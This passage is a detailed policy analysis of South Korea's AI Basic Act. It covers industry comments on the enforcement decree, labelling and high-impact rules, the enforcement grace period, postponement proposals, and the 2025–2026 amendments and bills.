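CCIA also asked for an exemption for fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a company trains a little further for its own purpose. If the count is cumulative, a start-up that adapts a model just above the threshold might inherit the safety duty after doing almost none of the training. Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration mentions such an exemption in the final rules.

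### What counts as high-impact AI

The drafts contained much more procedure than substance on high-impact AI. Under the September version, a company that asked the minister for a ruling would get an answer within 30 days, or 60 in complex cases. If the company disagreed, it had ten days to ask again. The minister then had to consult an expert committee and reply within another 30 days.

CCIA thought this too slow for companies trying to comply in good faith. It proposed an answer within 15 days for systems unlikely to be high-impact, or immunity for companies that launched on a reasonable judgment while they waited. The November draft kept the original time limits. The Act lets companies release products while they wait, which reduces the burden of the delay, but a company that guesses wrong is in breach from the day its product launches.

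The minister must weigh factors such as how severe and how frequent a risk is, but none has a threshold at which it becomes decisive. The ministry planned to agree on criteria for each field with the ministry responsible for it, and to publish them in guidelines. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen finds that the guidelines do a lot to clarify the law but notes that they are not legally binding. According to the Stimson Center, the Human Rights Commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably lead to gaps and loopholes.

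Civil society groups called the result "virtually non-existent" regulation, according to *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025), a report from the business newspaper Hankyung. They had hoped the government would use its power to add fields to the Act's list, but the November draft added none. As an example of what the draft left out, Lee cites the robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel deployed at a steelworks in Dangjin in August 2025. Critics accused the company of using them to watch its workers. The draft guidelines generally excluded surveillance technology that does not directly threaten life or physical safety.

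That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act, which protects basic rights as well as physical safety. But it probably makes little difference to the robot dogs. Workplace surveillance is not one of the listed fields, so they would fall outside the definition even if the guidelines gave privacy more weight. The ministry could have added that field, because the Assembly had expressly allowed the decree to do so.

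### Hospitals, banks and employers

The second complaint in Lee's report was that hospitals using AI for diagnosis, banks using it for loan decisions and employers using it for hiring would all count as "users" with no duties, not even to explain how they used AI.

The ministry had little choice about employers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. It could have read the definition to include hospitals and banks, since a diagnosis and a loan are both services, but it chose the reading that imposes fewer duties.

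CCIA also objected to this reading, because it wanted to move responsibility away from the companies that develop AI, many of them American. It asked the ministry to define a "user" as the person who finally receives an AI product or service, rather than a company that builds AI into its own services. Under that definition, the patient would be the user and the hospital a deployer. Much the same wording in the decree would have satisfied the civic groups, who wanted someone to owe duties to the patient. Shin & Kim report no such change, and describe users as those who receive AI products or services and fall outside the law's regulatory scope.

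### Developers and deployers

The drafts also had to divide the duties in Article 34 between the company that develops a high-impact system and the one that offers a service with it. For example, a recruitment agency that uses purchased software to screen applicants for its clients is a deployer, because it provides a service. Under the draft, the agency counted as having met all its duties if it made no major change to how the software worked and the software company had taken all or some of the first three measures in Article 34 (risk management, explanation and user protection).

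BSA asked the ministry to delete this rule for two reasons. First, BSA argued that it was unclear what counted as a major change. Nearly every deployer configures or fine-tunes the systems it buys, and the agency might well train the software further on its clients' past hires. Second, some of the duties make sense only for the deployer. Human oversight of the screening has to happen at the agency, where staff see the applicants. The ministry's own draft guidelines gave deployers tasks of this kind.

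This second reason is strong, especially because the rule excused the deployer entirely even if the developer had done only part of its share. But CCIA kept the rule in the redraft it sent to the ministry, while also making deployers mainly responsible for the same duties. One paragraph would have given deployers a duty that the next removed. The ministry therefore had no united industry position to follow, and it is unclear whether it changed the rule before January.

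Both associations agreed that the Article 34 duties should depend on how a system is used. BSA wanted the ministry to confirm that these duties did not apply to general-purpose models as such, which companies can use for both harmless and risky purposes. CCIA asked for a narrower definition of high-impact AI for the same reason.

The drafts went beyond the Act in one way that helps affected persons. They required companies to publish the main contents of their risk and explanation plans, their measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person in charge of overseeing the system. CCIA objected that the Act does not require companies to publish any of this, which is a serious legal point because there are limits on what a decree may add to its statute. The draft exempted only trade secrets, and CCIA also wanted to exempt personal, security-related and commercially sensitive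 information.

The ministry kept the requirement. According to Shin & Kim, a company may post the information on its website or at its premises. The only exemption they mention is still for trade secrets. The posted information lets a rejected job applicant find out whom to write to at the software company.

The decree's rules on impact assessment are surprisingly detailed, given that companies only have to try to fulfil this duty. The November draft listed seven items, starting with the groups and rights affected and ending with a plan for improvements. The ministry's examples included a recruitment system that discriminates against job seekers by sex. CCIA asked that deployers lead these assessments and be free to reuse ones they had already made under international standards.

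### Labels that people can see

The labelling rule became stricter between September and November. At first, a company could mark ordinary AI output in a form readable by people or machines. In November the ministry added that a company using only a machine-readable mark must also tell people at least once, for example in text or by voice, that generative AI produced the output.

BSA wanted the September version back. It argued that the addition turned a choice between two duties into a requirement to meet both, and that it contradicted the ministry's draft guidelines, which accepted invisible marks that software can check. It also asked what "at least once" meant in a long conversation with a chatbot, and predicted that people would stop reading notices if they saw too many.

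The ministry had a reason for the change, since people cannot detect an invisible mark without the right software. But a single notice reaches only the person who generated the picture, who already knows it is artificial, and not the people who later come across it on social media. The guidelines that accompanied the final decree address this problem more directly. According to the International Trade Administration, they allow flexible notices, such as logos and pop-ups, for output that stays inside a service, and expect clearer labels on output that users can download or share.

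It is unclear whether the decree itself gave BSA what it wanted. Shin & Kim's summary of the final rule lists both methods as options for companies and doesn't mention the extra notice, but a summary could easily leave it out. Deepfakes, however, must carry a label that users can clearly recognise.

BSA also asked the ministry to put the deepfake duty on whoever publishes the material, and to apply it only when the material becomes public. A company that sells an image generator cannot know whether a customer will present a picture as real. But many people who post deepfakes are private individuals, whom the Act does not bind, so if the decree had exempted the companies, often nobody would have had to label the material.

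BSA also asked to exempt minor edits that leave the meaning of the material unchanged, such as adjusting the brightness of a photograph, blurring a number plate or adding subtitles to a press conference. This exemption would have done the public very little harm, and the EU's AI Act has a similar one. The exceptions in Shin & Kim's summary are narrower, covering cases where the use of AI is obvious and AI that a company uses only for its internal business.

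### Which foreign companies need a representative

A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million, by the International Trade Administration's conversion), if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or if it had an average of a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year. The representative submits the safety results required by Article 32, asks the minister to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its Article 34 duties.

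BSA objected that the revenue tests count worldwide sales. A large foreign manufacturer with a few hundred Korean users of a minor AI feature would need a representative, while a smaller company with 900,000 daily users might not. BSA proposed counting only revenue from Korean users. The final tests, as Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration describe them, do not include this limit.

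The ministry did change the fourth condition that requires a company to appoint a representative. Under the November version, a company of any size needed one if the government asked it for data after an incident involving its AI service. Now it needs one only after being fined for disobeying the minister's order. The change eases the burden on small foreign companies but makes the rule much less useful, because a representative helps the ministry most at the start of an investigation, when officials need someone in the country to answer their questions. Under the final rule, the ministry must investigate the company, issue an order and impose a fine before the company needs a representative. BSA's December comments did not request this change, and there is no record of anyone else requesting it.

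### Investigations and the grace period

The November draft contained two of the exceptions to investigations that the ministry had offered start-ups in the spring. Officials could decline to investigate if they already had enough evidence, or if the complaint had an improper purpose, such as private gain or obstructing officials' work.

BSA thought this was far too little. The draft had no criteria for recognising an improper complaint, and the Act still let the ministry proceed on suspicion alone. BSA wanted the ministry to need reasonable grounds before investigating and a court's permission before inspecting company premises. The Act does not contain a reasonable-grounds standard, and a requirement for court permission would normally belong in a statute rather than a decree.

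The companies had more success on timing. CCIA asked the ministry to delay enforcement for at least six months, and preferably a year. In September the ministry had already promised a guidance period without fines, and in November it said the period would last at least one year. It also planned a support centre for companies and help paying for certification and impact assessments.

BSA replied that a pause in fines was not enough. The ministry had said the pause would have practically the same effect as suspending the rules, but companies would still be legally bound from 22 January. Officials could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue orders, exposing companies to expense and bad publicity. BSA wanted Articles 31 to 36 suspended. That would have required an act of the Assembly, because the decree could not postpone duties whose start date was set by the statute.

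The ministry's final policy met the practical part of this objection by deferring investigations and corrective orders, as well as fines, for at least a year. Shin & Kim report that the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life or human rights violations that cause serious social problems. Others besides BSA wanted this, and the start-ups' complaints may have mattered more to a ministry that hoped to build up the domestic industry. In a December survey by Startup Alliance, cited by the Stimson Center, 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply.

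Civil society groups saw the delay as the draft's third main fault, after its narrow scope and its treatment of hospitals and employers as users. They lost more from the delay in investigations than from the delay in the small fines, because an investigation could have produced the first public findings about how companies were carrying out their duties.

The grace period still applies in December 2026 and lasts until at least 22 January 2027. The ministry set only a minimum length, so it can extend the grace period without asking the Assembly. In July 2026 the Stimson Center considered an extension undecided and advised against one. It recommended phasing in enforcement, as the EU has done, with higher penalties than the Act allows.

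## Attempts to postpone the duties, and the first amendment

The grace period on fines and investigations was a compromise. Companies had wanted the Assembly to suspend the duties themselves, and began asking within weeks of promulgation. At a Science Committee hearing on 25 February 2025, industry speakers called for two or three years without AI regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. They worried about watermarks, the scope of high-impact AI and the ministry's power to investigate. They also complained about the competition regulator's rules for online platforms.

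Another, milder request at the hearing was to apply the rules gradually and define clearly in the decree whom they covered. The ministry could do most of that on its own authority, but a suspension of two or three years needed a new statute.

### DeepSeek and the change of policy in Washington

In the week the act was promulgated, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an openly available model, and President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Both events strengthened the companies' case. The Center for Free Enterprise (2025), a South Korean free-market think tank, used them to argue for lighter rules in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a paper that grew out of a seminar it held three days after promulgation.

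The paper argues that DeepSeek intensified the race between the United States and China by matching a leading American model at a fraction of the training cost. The United States was loosening its rules in response, and even the EU was turning towards industrial policy. Earlier AI summits had concentrated on safety, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 governments talked mainly about technology and competitiveness. The centre concluded that AI regulation was shifting worldwide from binding to voluntary rules, and that South Korea's decree should lean towards promoting AI.

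The paper's own figures fit this conclusion badly. The paper reproduces Stanford University's count of AI laws from 2016 to 2023, in which laws restricting AI increased while laws expanding its use did not. The count ends before Trump's return, so it can't show that the centre was wrong about 2025, but it does mean that the claim of a worldwide shift rested on a few months of news. DeepSeek is also an awkward example, because a Korean company that trained a model with as little computing would have had no safety duty under the threshold the ministry later chose.

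The centre wanted a flexible decree, investigations only where there was reasonable suspicion and evidence, and an exemption for research and unreleased systems like the one in the EU's AI Act. It did not ask for a postponement. It also noticed that Article 3 lets affected persons receive an explanation but does not specify which company has to give it. Civil society groups had made a similar complaint on behalf of affected persons, while the centre was concerned for companies.

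### The proposal to wait until 2029

Hwang Jung-a, whose AI bill had been one of the 19, took up the demand for a delay. MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025) reported that she and other Democrats proposed in April 2025 to postpone Articles 31 to 35 by three years. She feared that premature regulation would make the country miss its chance to become an AI power as global competition intensified. The rest of the Act, including all its support for industry, would still have taken effect on schedule.

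The bill would have left the ministry with almost nothing to enforce until January 2029. Companies would not have had to label AI output, assess the risks of very large systems or manage those of high-impact AI. The ministry would have kept its power to investigate under Article 40 but had nothing to investigate. Article 36 was not on Hwang's list, so large foreign companies would still have needed a domestic representative, even though that representative's main tasks concern the duties she wanted to suspend. Nothing on record explains the omission, which may have been an oversight.

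The three-year delay was also politically convenient. The 22nd Assembly's term ends in May 2028, so the next Assembly would have had several months to extend the delay before any company had to comply.

ITIF analysts Kim and Omaar wanted the Assembly to rewrite the duties instead of postponing them. In September 2025 they proposed deleting the disclosure rules in Article 31 and the compute threshold in Article 32. They also proposed narrowing the definition of an AI system, which they thought could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. Each ministry would set measurable targets for AI in its own field, and the national standards institute would design the tests. These would replace the plans and records required by Articles 33 to 35. A company selling recruitment software, for example, would have to show how the software treated applicants, not just that it had a risk plan.

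Replacing the existing duties with tests is an attractive idea, because a company can keep perfect records about a system that discriminates. But someone has to design the tests first, and deleting the duties before the tests were ready would have left applicants with less protection in the meantime. 김 and 오마르 also asked for a period of warnings before fines, the only one of their requests that the ministry was already preparing to grant.

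### Why the date stayed

President Lee Jae Myung's government, which took office in June 2025, was no more eager to regulate than its predecessor. It wanted a light decree and more than tripled the AI budget, from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion for 2026, according to 김 and 오마르. But it kept 22 January 2026 as the starting date for both the duties and the support.

The Stimson Center explains the grace period as a response to the calls for delay, including the proposal to wait until January 2029, and to the EU's delays in applying its AI Act. This explains why companies got relief, but only partly why the government preferred a grace period to a postponement. Protecting the promotional measures cannot be the reason, because Hwang's bill would not have affected them. The government also had an opportunity to postpone the duties, since Lee's party had a majority in the Assembly, which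 amended the Act 23 days before it took effect and could have changed the date in the same text.

The most likely reason is that the grace period gave companies most of what they wanted with less political damage. The government could still present South Korea as the second jurisdiction with a general AI law, and the ministry could still step in after a serious incident. In return, companies had to accept that the ministry, rather than a statute, would decide when enforcement began.

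Hwang's bill did not become law before the duties began. By October 2025 she was asking the science minister to delay enforcement, which he could do without the Assembly.

### Nine bills become the first amendment

On 30 December 2025 the Assembly passed an amendment that merged nine revision bills, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The government promulgated it on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311. As with the 19 bills of 2024, the merger makes it unclear which bill each clause came from, and MLex's summary of the ministry's announcement does not name the nine sponsors. The law's addenda also list an act of 1 October 2025, which was probably a technical change following that autumn's reorganisation of the ministries.

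The amendment mostly gave a legal basis to things the government had already announced. The clearest case is the presidential committee, which Lee's government had enlarged and renamed by presidential decree in September 2025. The amendment put the new name into Article 7. The Assembly had done much the same with President Yoon's committee in 2024.

The other changes support the use and development of AI. The table, based on Shin & Kim's descriptions, lists them alongside the details the ministry proposed on 21 May 2026 in a draft revision of the enforcement decree.

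| Article | The amendment | The draft decree |
|---|---|---|
| 3(5) | Gives people who have difficulty using AI a say in AI policy | Widens the group, for example to job seekers and farmers |
| 16(3) | Public bodies must consider AI products and services first when they buy | Covers products confirmed by the AI promotion association or listed by the ministry |
| 17-2 | The state may pay some or all of the cost of AI for people who have difficulty using it | Adds science and engineering staff, and university talent outside the capital region |
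| 18(3) | Ministries may support AI start-ups through the state's venture capital fund | Lets a ministry ask the fund's manager for an AI investment plan |
| 22-2 | Universities, companies and others may set up AI research institutes with the minister's permission | Sets conditions on equipment, staff and finances, and lists the state's support |

Another new article, 22-3, provides for research institutions "for securing AI technology", according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's English list of articles (2026). It is probably the basis for the national AI research institute that MLex mentions.

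The same list suggests that the amendment did not change the main duties. Articles 31 to 36 keep their places and subjects, as do the articles on investigations and fines. Headings alone cannot rule out changes to the wording within an article. But neither MLex nor The Legal Wire, a legal news service, mentions a change to any duty, and Shin & Kim, which advises companies on compliance, is unlikely to have overlooked one.

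### Two starting dates

The committee's new name and the support for skilled staff took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, because they needed no further rules. The provisions on procurement, costs and research institutes needed the revised decree, so they took effect on 21 July, six months after the amendment was promulgated. MLex reported that most of the amended provisions would start in January, which may be true by number.

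The public had about four weeks, until 19 June, to comment on the draft decree, compared with 40 days for the original decree. The cabinet approved the revision on 14 July, which left public bodies and their suppliers a week to adapt to the final rules.

### Who is vulnerable, and what counts as AI

The draft decree calls people with poor access to AI "vulnerable." The group includes people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, recipients of basic welfare, women whose careers have been interrupted, job seekers, employees of small firms outside the capital region, and people in farming and fishing. According to Shin & Kim, the reasoning is that powerful AI services are expensive and people who cannot afford them may fall behind.

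This is a sensible aim, but it has little to do with the harm that AI can do to people. The rejected job applicant who had taken two years off to care for a parent fits the new category both as a job seeker and as a woman with an interrupted career. The state may now help pay for her to use an AI service, but she still has no procedure for finding out why the software rejected her.

The draft procurement rule raises a conflict of interest because the AI promotion association would decide which suppliers get priority in public contracts, and those suppliers may be its own members. A supplier qualifies if the association confirms that its product uses AI. Civil society groups had already opposed the association as a likely lobby. The ministry can add products by public notice, but as the draft is described, it cannot use that power to remove any.

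The confirmation establishes that a product contains AI but does not assess its safety. That could weaken Article 35's priority for products with an impact assessment. A welfare office choosing software to screen benefit claims might now have to favour an assessed product under Article 35 and any confirmed AI product under another article. Unless the ministry decides which rule takes precedence, suppliers have less reason to pay for an assessment.

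### A second round of changes

The cabinet approved another amendment on 13 October 2026, according to the Financial News's *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과* (2026), and it takes effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation. It requires those who build AI training data in government projects to supply the data to AI Hub, a public platform. They may withhold data on grounds such as trade secrets, privacy, copyright or national security, and they initially decide for themselves whether those grounds apply.

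This helps developers find publicly funded data, but it is not the disclosure duty that the culture ministry had sought in 2024. An illustrator cannot use it to find out whether a private company copied her drawings.

Members of the Assembly were meanwhile proposing changes to the duties themselves. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and described these eight:

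| Introduced (2026) | Lead sponsor | Party | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | – | – | Count children and adolescents as vulnerable |
| 25 June | Kim Hyun | Democratic | Make companies limit in advance what AI agents may do |
| 26 June | Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic | Allow the use of training data that is not personal information |
| 8 July | Kim Woo-young | Democratic | Exempt simple editing from AI labels |
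| 21 July | Chae Hyun-il | Democratic | Require security reviews before public bodies use AI |
| 26 July | Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Divide labelling between developers and deployers |
| 3 August | Kim Seong-won | People Power | Let the state designate and manage high-risk models |
| – | Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | Add decisions about workers to the high-impact list |

(The date of the first bill comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to expand AI vulnerable groups* (2026). The bill of 20 July on discrimination and human rights falls within the same weeks, so it is either the ninth or Jeon's.)

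Kim Seong-won's bill is the most surprising, because two years earlier he had written one of the lightest AI bills. He now argued that powerful new models threatened national security and public safety, and that the Act had no separate system for controlling them. His bill would let the state designate a model as dangerous. If designation does not depend on training compute, the bill would cover efficient models trained with too little compute to fall under Article 32.

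Jeon's bill would add job placement, task allocation and personnel management to the high-impact list, which already covers hiring. It would probably cover software that ranks warehouse staff and assigns their shifts. But unless the bill also changes the definition of a user, most of the new duties would fall on the software company, not the employer.

Two of the bills concern labels, perhaps because companies have asked so many questions about them. By September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, 212 of them on the transparency duty, according to the Electronic Times's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Ahn's bill would require developers to add a machine-readable mark and companies offering the service to add a visible one. (Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on differentiated generative artificial intelligence* (2026) dates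 what is presumably the same bill to 27 July.) This division is clearer than the present rule, at least where the developer and the service provider are different companies.

Kim Woo-young's exemption for simple editing is riskier, because 안's summary counts generating a background as simple editing. A new background can place a politician at a rally he never attended. The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation* presents the exemption as a reasonable revision of the labelling rules, which it is for colour correction. The test BSA proposed in 2025, whether an edit leaves the meaning unchanged, is safer.

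Human rights lawyers told the Stimson Center that labeling an AI-generated image does not protect the person it depicts, and neither bill addresses this problem. In January 2026, the month the Act took effect, xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Viewers can learn from a watermark that such an image is artificial, but the victim has to rely on the criminal law against sexual deepfakes.

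By 7 August the Science Committee had received seven of the nine bills, and the other two were in their public notice period. There is no sign that any of them has passed since.

### New rights and a law for defence

In September 2026 Cha Ji-ho, a Democrat, and 11 others introduced a bill for a separate law that would let people use public AI services without discrimination and demand an explanation or review of an AI decision, as ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reported. Its stated purpose is to supplement an Act designed around industry, technology and safety. The bill revives part of Hwang Hee's 2024 proposal, and its provision for review goes further than the Act's explanation principle.

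Two months later, on 6 November, the presidential committee took the opposite approach and decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The decision does not bind members of the Assembly, but it makes the ministries less likely to support a bill like Cha's.

The committee made an exception for defence and security, which Article 4(2) excludes from the Act, and decided to pursue a separate law for them. Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, had suggested such a law to the Judiciary Committee, and almost two years later the government was still planning one.
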